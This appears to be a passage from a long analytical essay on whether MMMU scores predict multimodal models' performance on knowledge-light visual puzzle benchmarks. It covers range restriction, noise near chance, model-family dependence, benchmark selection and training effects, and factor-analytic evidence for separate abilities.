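Here $r$ is the correlation in the full group, and $u$ is the standard deviation (spread) of MMMU scores in the smaller group divided by that in the full group. The standard deviation is 14.3 points for all 27 models and 5.2 for the 12 strong ones, so $u$ is 0.37. With $r$ at 0.885, the formula gives 0.57.

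The actual figure of 0.75 is higher than that, so MMMU predicts puzzle scores among the strong models better than range restriction alone would suggest. The formula assumes a straight line, but the real relationship bends upwards. An extra 10 points on MMMU goes with about 2 extra points on the puzzles below an MMMU score of 60%, and about 9 above it.

With only 12 models, a single model's scores can also change the correlation a lot. It is 0.91 without Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 0.87 if the newer version's MMMU score replaces the old one. Even if the 12 models were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around 0.75 would run from about 0.3 to 0.9, so little can be concluded from the difference between 0.89 and 0.75.

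Much narrower groups can cause real trouble. The list leaves out six of the 33 models in the study, including o4-mini, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three of the four best at the puzzles. Developers' own figures for these models on MMMU are almost identical:

| Model | MMMU | Predicted puzzle score | Actual puzzle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.9 | 48.1 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 47.7 | 49.5 |
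| o4-mini | 81.6 | 47.5 | 57.0 |

Of the three models, the one with the lowest MMMU score is the best at puzzles, though the Gemini figures may again come from different versions. The line predicts puzzle scores within a point of each other, and the actual scores differ by up to 7.5 points. Yet all three models score above 81% on MMMU and do better on the puzzles than nearly every model in the list, so adding them raises the overall correlation to 0.91. Their MMMU scores correctly predicted that they would be strong at puzzles but were useless for choosing among them.

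Both points also apply to benchmarks other than puzzles. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of quality-adjusted prices for AI services, the raw score on one benchmark had a correlation of only 0.21 with estimated capability within a narrow band of ability. A correlation between two benchmarks always depends on the models included as well as the tests, and the choice of models can even reverse its sign. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) compared a mathematics test with a test of multi-step reasoning, both text-only, and found a correlation of about 0.5 across 4,576 models but −0.64 in a selected group of 188.

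### Scores near chance carry little information

The relationship bends because the weaker models score close to the floor on the puzzles. Seven of them score between 25.3% and 28.5% there, so puzzle scores mostly don't separate these models, although their MMMU scores range from 31.4% to 42.7%.

The typical effect of luck on a score is its standard error. For a model that answers each of $n$ questions correctly with probability $p$, it is

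$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 1,168 puzzles and $p$ of 0.25, the standard error is 1.3 points. The seven models' scores span 3.2 points, so their ranking within this group means very little.

Song and colleagues list the better result for models that they tested with two prompts, which biases those scores slightly upward. A model that guesses at random both times will average about 25.7% on its better attempt, rather than 25%. This also helps to explain why Qwen2-VL-2B looks so good for its size, because its listed score is much higher than its other result.

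Scores on single categories are much noisier. With 209 inductive puzzles, a score near chance has a standard error of 3.0 points. Luck affects both scores in a comparison between two models, so a gap has to reach about 8.5 points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Song and colleagues' main results cover 18 models, or 153 pairs. Only six pairs differ by that much on induction, about as many as luck alone would produce. These scores don't support statements such as "Claude 3.7 Sonnet is better at induction than Gemini 2.0 Flash" (26.8% against 24.4%).

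More questions would help somewhat. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with tables of data, includes a proof that two rankings agree more closely as the tests grow, at a rate that depends on the pair of models hardest to tell apart. But if the puzzles stayed this hard, separating models that are all nearly guessing would take a huge number of them. Easier puzzles or stronger models would reduce the number needed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, scored 38.8% on induction, more than four standard errors above chance.

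### The 27 models are not 27 independent cases

The usual margin of error for a correlation of 0.89 across 27 cases is 0.76 to 0.95. That calculation assumes the cases are independent, but these aren't. Eight of the models belong to the LLaVA family and eight to the Qwen family, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet counts twice, with thinking on and off. Some models are also linked across families, since Song and colleagues class the LLaVA-OneVision models as Qwen-based and Cambrian-8B as Llama-based.

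Related models share training data and design, so they tend to have similar scores on both tests. If one developer happened to be good at exam questions and puzzles for unrelated reasons, each of its models would score well on both by the same coincidence. So the true margin of error is wider than 0.76 to 0.95, though it's hard to say by how much.

A partial check is to separate the differences between model families from those within them. The average scores of the seven families (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, LLaVA, Llama, Qwen and Cambrian) have a correlation of about 0.95. When each model is compared only with the average of its own family, the correlation is 0.72. Within a family, then, the models that do better on MMMU also tend to do better on the puzzles, so the link isn't just a matter of some developers being better than others.

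The second figure is more informative because models in a family have much in common apart from size. It still can't show that the two tests measure the same ability, since a bigger model may score higher on each for different reasons.

### Why 0.8 against 0.4 doesn't settle the matter

Song and colleagues report that knowledge accuracy correlates with score at 0.8 on MMMU and 0.4 on VisualPuzzles. Although these figures seem to support a divide between the tests, each describes a correlation within one benchmark, and neither compares scores across the two. Both could be correct even if MMMU scores predicted VisualPuzzles scores perfectly.

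The 0.4 is also likely too low because so many models score close to full marks on the puzzle checklists, which is known as a ceiling effect. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), which studies models trained to grade other models' answers, reports a similar case. In one test category, every model scored between 90% and 95%, and correlations with other benchmarks were relatively low.

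The small number of checklist items for VisualPuzzles makes this worse. Its 50 questions gave only 55 items, while the 50 MMMU questions gave about 195. For a model that knows 93% of the puzzle concepts, the standard error is 3.4 points, and most differences between models scoring 90% or more are no larger than that. The standard error on the MMMU checklists is about the same, but the models' scores range from below 50% to nearly 80%, so luck matters much less.

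Song and colleagues also tested only 22 open models. If the calculation included all of them, a correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from zero to 0.7, and a correlation of 0.8 with a true value between about 0.6 and 0.9. The difference between the two correlations is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

If it is real and large, then taken with the 0.89, it suggests that MMMU scores predict puzzle scores well even though the knowledge the puzzles require hardly varies between the stronger models. The link must then come from something else that MMMU rewards, such as accurate reading of images, sound reasoning, or generally better training.

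### Shortcuts or a shared ability?

Scores on the different categories within VisualPuzzles are also highly correlated. Song and colleagues suspect that shortcuts explain this, partly because people may use a different mental process for each category.

According to the study, its correlations between puzzle categories use the 18 models in the main results. Recalculating all ten from the published category scores gives almost the same maximum (0.93 instead of 0.94, for algorithmic and deductive puzzles) but a much higher minimum (0.42 instead of 0.11, for analogical and inductive puzzles). The categories seem to be more closely related than the reported minimum implies.

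Shortcuts would produce a high correlation only if they helped stronger models more than weaker ones in both categories. A trick that helped every model equally would leave the correlation unchanged. Stronger models may benefit more, since they may also be better at spotting which option looks right. But o4-mini solved 65.3% of the algorithmic puzzles and 75.5% of the deductive ones, and surface patterns seem unlikely to explain scores that high on questions about counting shapes and scheduling matches.

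The comparison with people doesn't help the argument much either. Song and colleagues cite research on the mental processes behind different kinds of reasoning, but they don't report how closely the volunteers' scores in different categories were correlated. Two tasks can involve different processes and still have highly correlated scores, because some people are better at both. We would need the same correlations for people to claim that models differ from them here.

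A shared ability is the simpler of the two explanations, but answer format is a serious third. About 89% of the algorithmic puzzles and 73% of the deductive ones have text options, while all the analogical puzzles and nearly all the inductive ones have picture options. So the two categories with the highest correlation are also the two in which models mostly choose between words or numbers. Song and colleagues don't compare models on algorithmic and deductive puzzles with the same format, which would separate the effect of format from that of a shared ability.

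There is also evidence against a *single* ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking scored 67.2% on algorithmic puzzles, slightly more than o4-mini, but only 44.1% on analogies, where o4-mini scored 68.7%. With 211 analogies, a 25-point gap is far too large to be luck. Analogical and spatial scores correlate at just 0.44, and spatial scores are further from the floor than inductive ones. Models seem to have a good deal of ability in common across categories, but they also differ in their particular strengths.

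Hardly any two models' inductive scores differ by more than chance could explain, but these scores still correlate with those in the other four categories, at 0.42 to 0.72. If they were pure noise, the correlations would be around zero. Models that are better at the other puzzles therefore seem to be slightly better at induction too, although the test usually can't show which of two models is ahead.

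A later experiment fits the idea of a shared ability better than the idea of shortcuts. Jin and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a new procedure without further training. The model can crop the image or measure its colours, and it lists the objects, relations and rules it finds. It then writes a program that solves the puzzle from that list alone. If the result looks wrong, the model can correct the list or the program.

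| Category | Ordinary prompt | With the new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 77.1 | 92.0 | 14.9 |
| Analogical | 63.0 | 76.3 | 13.3 |
| Deductive | 83.5 | 92.5 | 9.0 |
| Inductive | 38.8 | 47.4 | 8.6 |
| Spatial | 47.6 | 66.4 | 18.8 |

One change improved all five categories. It makes the model record the contents of the picture and compute an answer from them, which is roughly the opposite of a shortcut. The gains could still have separate causes. For example, better measurement might help on spatial puzzles and the program on algorithmic ones. We also can't tell from a 2026 model's result how the models of early 2025 reached their answers. But the result does make it more plausible that the categories rise together because they share some difficulties. Those difficulties aren't confined to puzzles, since a model also has to read the picture correctly before it can answer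 a question about a circuit diagram or an X-ray.

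## Do other knowledge-light tests show the same gap, and do newer models still have it?

Four other knowledge-light benchmarks released between April 2025 and May 2026 also show a gap between people and models, which suggests that the gap on VisualPuzzles isn't due only to the puzzles Song and colleagues chose. (There are other such benchmarks, including VisFactor, which adapts psychologists' tests of visual cognition.) By November 2026, models had passed the human score on one of the four and closed most of the gap on another. Much of that improvement came from changing how the models view the image, which barely affected their MMMU scores.

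### What the four tests contain

*VisuLogic* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 puzzles collected from public websites. Many resemble the inductive puzzles in VisualPuzzles, with rules about the number of lines or angles, rotation, or symmetry. Almost a quarter of the questions involve solids, such as folding a flat pattern into a box. The headline figures were the same when Xu and colleagues presented the benchmark in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

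BabyVision covers simpler skills. Its 388 questions are based on textbooks for children under 12 and on standard tests of visual development (Chen, Xie and colleagues, *Baby Vision*, 2026). In one question, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the solver must match each item to its bin. In others, the solver counts stacked blocks, finds the way through a maze or matches an object to its shadow.

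VisReason, the benchmark in *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026), has 1,505 questions in ten categories, including spot-the-difference, sudoku, board-game positions and working out where a photograph was taken. Some questions are multiple choice, and others require a short answer or a box drawn around part of the image.

The fourth benchmark, *VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025), uses real photographs. It appeared at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, in 2026. It has more than 19,000 questions in three levels. In most Level 1 questions, a small square of a photograph is blank, and the solver picks the missing piece from four similar-looking patches. Level 2 has three-by-three grids of photographs in which each row follows a rule about colour, number or orientation. Level 3 combines several such properties.

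The table gives scores in percent from the four papers. The models had no tools for cropping or measuring the image.

| Test and release date | Chance level | Human score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisuLogic, April 2025 | 24.9 | 51.4 | 28.1 (Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro) |
| VisRes Bench Level 1, December 2025 | 25 | 90.4 | 33.3 (Gemini 2.5) |
| VisRes Bench Level 2, December 2025 | 25 | not measured | 62.3 (Gemini 2.5) |
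| VisRes Bench Level 3, December 2025 | 25 | not measured | 34.4 (GPT-5) |
| BabyVision, January 2026 | about 9 | 94.1 | 49.7 (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) |
| VisReason, May 2026 | no single figure | 71.4 | 47.5 (Gemini 3 Pro) |

The BabyVision chance level of about 9% is an estimate of the average score from guessing among four options on the 135 multiple-choice questions and getting all the others wrong. VisReason mixes too many answer formats for even a rough estimate.

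### How much of the gap is real?

People beat models on every test that had a human baseline, but the size of the gap depends a lot on how it was measured.

On VisuLogic, the models' scores were barely distinguishable from random guessing. Xu and colleagues tested 20 vision language models without special training. On a test of this length, the luckiest of 20 random guessers would typically score about 27.5%, and only three models beat that, by at most about half a percentage point. Because of this floor effect, the 2025 scores can't show which models were better at these puzzles or whether MMMU scores predicted performance on them.

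People don't score very high on VisuLogic either. A hundred graduate students in science and engineering answered ten questions each, with two to five minutes per question. The human score was 51.4% without hints and 83.6% with a hint about the solution. A model that scores 51.4% has therefore matched people working quickly without help, but it is still far from mastering the puzzles.

The BabyVision baseline is more reliable, because 16 adults answered all 388 questions. The comparison with children is much rougher, because Chen and colleagues gave only 20 of the questions to groups of 3-, 6-, 10- and 12-year-olds, all from one school population. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds, a difference of four questions. It did better than the three-year-olds, although Chen and colleagues write that even children that young solve such tasks "effortlessly".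 Most of the other leading models did worse than the three-year-olds.

Gemini's overall score also averages very uneven results. It correctly answered 83.3% of the questions about following lines, on which most other models scored close to zero, but only 20.5% of those about counting stacked blocks, which every adult answered correctly.

VisReason shows how answer format can widen a gap. In its spot-the-difference category, a model has to give the coordinates of a box around each difference. A box counts only if its overlap with the correct box is more than half of the total area the two cover, so a model can notice that a button is missing and still get no credit because its coordinates are off. Gemini 3 Pro scored 4.8%, against 77.4% for people. Without the two categories that involve drawing boxes, the average gap between people and Gemini falls from 24 points to 16.

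Two other choices probably widened the gap further. Each human volunteer answered questions in areas that suited their strengths, and to save money, the team ran Gemini at low reasoning effort, which limits how long the model reasons. The team also tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, at three effort settings, and its score rose from 28.1% at low effort to 33.2% at high effort.

VisReason also tests some knowledge. Working out where a photograph was taken depends on knowing what places, signs and buildings look like. Gemini scored 76.0% in this category and people scored 80.0%, the smallest gap among the ten categories. That fits the idea that models do best where stored knowledge helps. But Gemini also came within 6 points of people on board-game positions, where models aren't held back by not knowing the basic rules. In the team's check, three models each solved all ten easy board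 problems and all ten easy sudokus.

The largest gap in the table, 57 points on VisRes Bench Level 1, compares five volunteers with models that saw fairly small images. When Malagurski Törtei and colleagues enlarged the images from 512 to 2,048 pixels on each side, GPT-5's score rose from 45.2% to 56.5%. (Their main results give GPT-5 only 31.1% on this level, perhaps because they use only the harder set of wrong options.) The higher score is still far below the human 90.4%, so image size explains only part of the gap.

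On the other two levels, the prompt gave models an advantage by telling them which property to look at and sometimes what type of rule to expect. Even so, GPT-5 solved 96% of the grids in which each row had a single colour but only 22% of those in which each row had a single orientation, a difference that a single average for "visual reasoning" would not show.

### Does the ranking change, or only the level?

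Chen and colleagues contrast Gemini 3 Pro's 49.7% on BabyVision with its 92.8% on MMMU. They give no source for the MMMU figure, which is higher than the best result in a later independent run by Vals AI, a company that tests models. Even if the figure is right, the comparison shows only that one model scored lower on one test than on another. Gemini also beat every other model on BabyVision by at least 15 points, so its scores are no evidence that models rank differently on the two tests.

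*ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on both kinds of test for four models from Chinese developers, so we can use it to check the ranking. The scores below are from 18 November 2026, for models at maximum reasoning effort and without tools. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU, MedXpertQA has medical questions, and WorldVQA tests knowledge about the things in the picture. ZeroBench has very hard visual questions.

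| Test | Kimi-K3 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | GLM-5.3-Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 86.4 | 84.5 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 82.0 | 78.7 | 77.2 | 77.3 |
| MedXpertQA | 75.2 | 69.3 | 73.3 | 70.3 |
| WorldVQA | 50.2 | 27.7 | 44.8 | 32.4 |
| BabyVision | 55.1 | 47.2 | 40.5 | 33.5 |
| VisuLogic | 47.1 | 39.4 | 39.7 | 33.0 |
| ZeroBench | 13.3 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 8.0 |

The four models rank in the same order by unrounded score on MMMU, BabyVision and ZeroBench. On VisuLogic, Qwen and GLM swap places, but they are only a quarter of a point apart.

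That agreement is limited evidence, because Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek score within a quarter of a point of one another on MMMU. The scores are consistent with each model answering a sample of 400 questions three times, so a quarter of a point would be three answers out of 1,200. The order of these three models on MMMU is therefore mostly luck. On BabyVision, Qwen leads DeepSeek by almost 14 points. The best of the four models on BabyVision also has the highest MMMU score, but the MMMU scores don't show how much the other three differ at solving puzzles. This is another case of range restriction, since nearly all the models score in the mid-80s on MMMU.

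The ranking changes on the two tests that depend most on knowledge, MedXpertQA and WorldVQA. Qwen comes last on both but second on BabyVision. GLM beats Qwen by 17 points on WorldVQA, a gap far too large to be luck, and trails it by nearly 7 on BabyVision. Four models are too few for a general rule, but the pattern fits the idea that MMMU predicts puzzle scores through something other than the knowledge it requires. Tests that mostly measure stored facts seem to predict puzzle scores less well.

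A less direct comparison involves Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026. It ranked first on MMMU with 89.3% in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), but tenth that same month in Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5 for Vision* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells computer-vision software. In Roboflow's test, it passed all 14 tasks about understanding objects but only 3 of the 10 that required counting them. The drop in rank may partly reflect chance, because the test has only 67 tasks. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash passed six more than Claude, and chance alone typically shifts such a difference by almost five. The tasks also include reading documents and finding product defects, so they aren't all puzzles.

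The puzzle tests agree well with each other. Six models took both BabyVision and VisReason:

| Model | BabyVision | VisReason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, thinking | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | 17.4 | 22.1 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 13.1 | 19.0 |

Only the last two models swap places between the two tests' rankings. Different teams wrote the tests and used different answer formats and effort settings, so the quirks of either test are unlikely to explain this much agreement. But the agreement doesn't show that puzzles need a separate ability, because a general difference in quality between the models would produce the same pattern.

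### Abstract puzzles that models receive as text

The best-known knowledge-light puzzles are probably those in the ARC-AGI tests. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every enclosed area with yellow. The solver has to infer the rule, apply it to a new grid and produce the result cell by cell. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with interactive tasks. An AI agent has to play unfamiliar games and is scored on how efficiently it works out their rules, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

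These puzzles need very little knowledge, but they are hard to compare with MMMU because models usually receive the grids as text or code, with a number for each cell's colour. Where a person sees a yellow square inside a blue frame, the model gets rows of digits. It may still find the two-dimensional pattern hard to recover, but it can't misjudge a colour or overlook a small shape.

The difference can be large. Malagurski Törtei and colleagues converted their photograph grids into text, describing each cell with a phrase such as "3 blue globes". GPT-5 solved 85.0% of the Level 2 puzzles from the text, compared with 49.8% from the images. On Level 3, its score rose from 34.4% to 66.0%. A high ARC score from text is therefore good evidence that a model can infer rules, but it doesn't show that the model could do the same from a picture. Such a score differs from an MMMU score both in how much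 knowledge the test requires and in whether the model has to interpret images.

Not every leading model has an official ARC score. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, declined to do its verified evaluation of Claude Fable 5, so there is no official result to compare with the model's first place on MMMU.

### Where the gaps stood in November 2026

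Vals AI reports that the leading models now slightly exceed the top of the human expert range on MMMU, 88.6%, and has archived the benchmark. At least two models have overtaken Claude Fable 5's 89.3% since June. Vals AI gives that score a margin of 0.7 points, so small differences near the top now mean little. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, led all others on MMMU-Pro in tests by the company Artificial Analysis.

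On puzzles, the answer depends on how the model sees the image. Zhan and colleagues tried two changes that require no further training. One is a program that estimates how much fine detail an image contains and resizes it accordingly before the model sees it. The other is a tool that lets the model zoom in on parts of the image, up to four times per question. Each enlarged part comes with a copy of the whole image to show where the part belongs.

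| Model | BabyVision, original image | BabyVision, resized | BabyVision, resized with zoom | VisuLogic, original image | VisuLogic, resized | VisuLogic, resized with zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 55.1 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 47.1 | 60.1 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 47.2 | 70.9 | 77.8 | 39.4 | 52.3 | 58.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.5 | 60.1 | 68.2 | 39.7 | 45.8 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33.5 | 48.5 | 59.4 | 33.0 | 42.7 | 46.7 |
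| People | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 51.4 |

With both changes, three of the four models beat the human score on VisuLogic, and Kimi and Qwen did so even without the zoom tool. On the original images, all four scored below humans, though Kimi came within about 4 points. The smallest gap on BabyVision is still 13 points, down from 44 in January.

Together, the two changes added between 25 and 31 points on BabyVision but only between 0.7 and 1.6 on MMMU. The models already score about 85% on MMMU, which leaves less room for improvement, but that can't explain so large a difference. So MMMU scores can rank models reasonably well and still hardly change when a single model gets much better at solving puzzles.

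Zhan and colleagues used 50 BabyVision images to study the problem that their zoom method addresses, so the method may suit that test particularly well. The gains were still 14 to 19 points on VisuLogic, which they didn't use for their detailed analyses.

Reasoning effort also affects scores. With both changes in place, Kimi scored 58.1% on BabyVision at low effort and 80.8% at maximum effort, so a puzzle score is hard to interpret without knowing the settings used.

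The gap on VisualPuzzles has almost closed, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's score in Jin and colleagues' list shows. ZeroBench remains very hard. Kimi reaches only 20.3% on it, even with resizing and the zoom tool. The VisReason and VisRes Bench scores are from 2025 models, so they can't show whether those gaps have closed since.

The strongest closed models may do better than any of the four in the table. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) reports improvements in vision. But better vision overall may not help with every kind of puzzle, given Gemini 3 Pro's uneven results on BabyVision.

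### Tests exist because models fail them

A research team probably won't publish a new visual test if current models score 95% on it, because a test that those models fail makes a more interesting paper. Published puzzle benchmarks are therefore not a fair sample of knowledge-light puzzles, and they make models look worse than a fair sample would.

Some tests select individual questions for their difficulty. ZeroBench consists of questions chosen because the leading models of early 2025 couldn't answer them. Malagurski Törtei and colleagues made two sets of wrong options for their Level 1 questions, one with random patches from the same photograph and one with the most similar patches. Their main paper reports only the results for the similar patches, because those are harder. This is a sensible way to build a demanding test, but it means the 33.3% result doesn't measure how well models match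 patches in general.

Choosing questions that a model got wrong can also distort rankings. Suppose two models each solve half of 1,000 candidate questions, and whether one model solves a question is independent of whether the other does. If a team keeps only the 500 questions that model A got wrong, model A scores 0% and model B scores 50%, although they are equally good. In practice, models tend to fail on many of the same questions, so the distortion would be smaller, but the test is still unfair to the models its makers used to filter the questions.

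Knowledge-heavy tests went through a similar selection. When building MMMU, Yue and colleagues discarded the questions they found too easy. At its release in late 2023, GPT-4V solved about 56% of it, roughly 33 points below the best human experts. That gap was similar in size to those on the puzzle tests at release, which were 23 points on VisuLogic, 24 on VisReason and 44 on BabyVision.

Part of the gap between a model's score of around 90% on MMMU and its 50% on BabyVision comes from the tests' ages rather than from the difference between knowledge and reasoning. MMMU dates from 2023 and BabyVision from 2026, so developers have had over two years longer to work on MMMU.

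### Then developers train for them

Once a test is public, developers can train models to do well on it. Xu and colleagues released 4,296 training puzzles of the same kinds as those in VisuLogic, and Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 for BabyVision. Training on such material is legitimate and may teach a model something useful, but it can also raise the score on one benchmark by more than it improves the underlying skill. A narrowing gap is therefore weaker evidence of progress than it seems.

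Employees of Alibaba and Moonshot AI helped write the BabyVision paper, and their companies' models, Qwen and Kimi, did best on the benchmark in November. Both companies knew early on what the benchmark contained. This doesn't show that either company trained for it, and Kimi also leads on MMMU. The largest Qwen3-VL model scored 22.2% in January, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 47.2% on the original images ten months later. We can't tell from these two scores how much of the gain came from general progress and how much from practice on similar questions.

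VisReason and VisualPuzzles also both take questions from China's civil service exam. A developer who trained a model on many of these exam questions could raise its scores on both benchmarks, which would make the improvement look more general than it was.

Testing models on new questions is the most direct way to check whether familiarity with the published ones raised their scores. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* describes how to update each category of VisReason, for instance with newly generated sudokus, positions from recent board-game tournaments and each year's new exam questions. If a model scored 70% on the published questions and 50% on equally hard new ones, about 20 points would come from familiarity with the test. The team has so far collected several dozen new questions for each of three categories. With 50 questions, chance typically moves a score by about 7 points, so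 a set that small would reveal only a large drop.

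## Do scores on the two kinds of test rise and fall together across many models?

Scores on the two kinds of test mostly rise and fall together. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the content is very different, and in one large collection of scores a single dimension accounts for about half of the variation. Knowledge and puzzle-solving still seem to be partly separate abilities, but the clearest evidence for this comes from only a handful of models or from comparisons that include people.

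The correlation of 0.89 between MMMU and VisualPuzzles can't show whether puzzles measure a separate ability, because we would see the same figure if every pair of benchmarks were closely correlated. To find out, we need to compare several tests of each kind.

### What a separate ability would look like

Tests of the same ability should correlate highly with each other and less with tests of other abilities. Psychologists call these properties convergent validity and discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks that correlate no more closely with each other than with a geography quiz. Their scores would give no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

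The correlations in this example table are invented. Two of the tests are exams and two are puzzles.

| | Medicine exam | Engineering exam | Analogies | Paper folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine exam | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Engineering exam | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Analogies | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Paper folding | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

These tests pass both checks. The exams correlate more closely with each other (0.8) than with the puzzles (0.6), and so do the puzzles.

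Factor analysis explains a table like this with a few underlying dimensions, called factors. It treats each score as a weighted sum of them. For the medicine exam, with every quantity scaled to the same spread, one solution is

$$\text{medicine score} = 0.77\,G + 0.45\,K + 0.45\,e$$

Here $G$ is a general factor that affects all four tests, $K$ is a knowledge factor that affects only the two exams, and $e$ is everything specific to the medicine exam, including luck. The puzzles have the same factor weights, called loadings, but with a puzzle factor in place of $K$.

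The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on each factor they share, summed over those factors. The two exams share $G$ and $K$, so their correlation is 0.77² + 0.45², or about 0.8. An exam and a puzzle share only $G$, so their correlation is 0.77², or about 0.6. In this example, the general factor accounts for about 60% of the variation in each test, and about another 20% comes from knowledge in the exams and from puzzle-solving in the puzzles.

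In a real analysis, researchers start from the correlations and search for loadings that reproduce them. They also have to decide how many factors to keep. A common method is parallel analysis, which runs the same calculation on random data and keeps only the factors that are larger than the random ones.

Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, used this method on 29 tasks with images. They found one dominant factor, removed its effect, and then found six smaller ones. Among the smaller factors, reading text in an image was distinct from reasoning in several steps. The study's four models date from 2023, but the result shows that a strong general factor can exist alongside narrower ones.

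Principal component analysis is closely related to factor analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation, then the one that captures the most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In the invented table, the first component weights all four tests equally and accounts for 75% of the variation. The second gives the exams and the puzzles weights of opposite sign and accounts for 15%.

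If every correlation in the table were two thirds, the distinction between exams and puzzles would disappear, but the first component would still account for exactly 75% of the variation. A large first component is therefore no evidence against separate abilities. The relevant question is whether the remaining variation has a pattern that separates knowledge from puzzles.

### Knowledge and reasoning in people

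Psychologists have long made a similar distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) uses the psychologist Raymond Cattell's definition of fluid intelligence as the ability to see relations, reason abstractly and solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skills a person has already acquired. The standard test of fluid intelligence is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the solver completes a three-by-three grid of abstract figures.

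Knowledge and reasoning ability are positively correlated in people, so someone who is good at Raven's matrices tends to know more than average. They are still distinct abilities, and modern theories place both under a general factor, much like the exams and puzzles in the invented table.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns one such theory into a scorecard for AI, with ten abilities worth up to 10 points each. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 8 for general knowledge but 0 for both on-the-spot reasoning and visual processing. GPT-5 (2025) scored 9, 7 and 4. Knowledge was already close to the maximum, so nearly all the improvement across these three abilities was in the other two. Two models are too few for a meaningful correlation, but GPT-4's scores show that a model can have a great deal of knowledge and very little measured reasoning ability.

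The human correlation may not carry over to models, because people acquire knowledge slowly, partly by reasoning about what they see and read, whereas a model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. MMMU also tests reasoning as well as knowledge, so its scores could correlate highly with puzzle scores even if knowledge and fluid reasoning were quite separate in models.

### One dimension accounts for much of the variation

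Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between more than a dozen benchmarks, most of them text-only. The median was 0.73. It then sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. For pairs in the same category the median was 0.79, and for pairs in different categories it was 0.68. (One passage of Epoch's explanation swaps the last two figures, but its summary gives them in this order.)

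These benchmarks only narrowly pass the check for discriminant validity, since a coding test predicts how models rank on a mathematics test almost as well as another mathematics test does. Epoch's categories don't separate knowledge tests from puzzles, so this is only indirect evidence about MMMU and VisualPuzzles.

Individual correlations in this collection can be very rough, because some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. With five models, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking lowers a perfect rank correlation to 0.9. The medians are steadier because they cover more than a hundred pairs.

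Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis. The first component explains about half of the variation. Its weights are all positive, and they are similar for the benchmarks that matter most (0.19 to 0.30), so it is close to a plain average. In a parallel analysis, the second component is borderline significant, and the rest are no larger than noise would produce.

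The second component has positive weights on tasks in which a model operates a computer or works through a long job on its own. It has negative weights on VideoMME (questions about videos), VPCT (predicting where a ball will roll in a picture) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (advanced mathematics). It is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025 score highest on it.

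This component puts VPCT, which needs almost no knowledge, on the same side as FrontierMath, which needs a great deal. They should be on opposite sides if the main difference between models, apart from overall quality, were between knowledge and puzzle-solving. A smaller division of this kind could still exist, particularly as few of the benchmarks are visual puzzles.

The size of the first component is also uncertain, because most models have no score on most of the tests. Epoch filled each gap with an estimate based on the five most similar cases. These estimates may make the scores look more one-dimensional than they are, because they add no independent variation.

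Text-only leaderboards can give even larger figures. Haznitrama and colleagues found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. A single factor accounts for the same share in both versions of the invented table, with and without a separate puzzle ability.

### Twenty tests from a psychologists' kit

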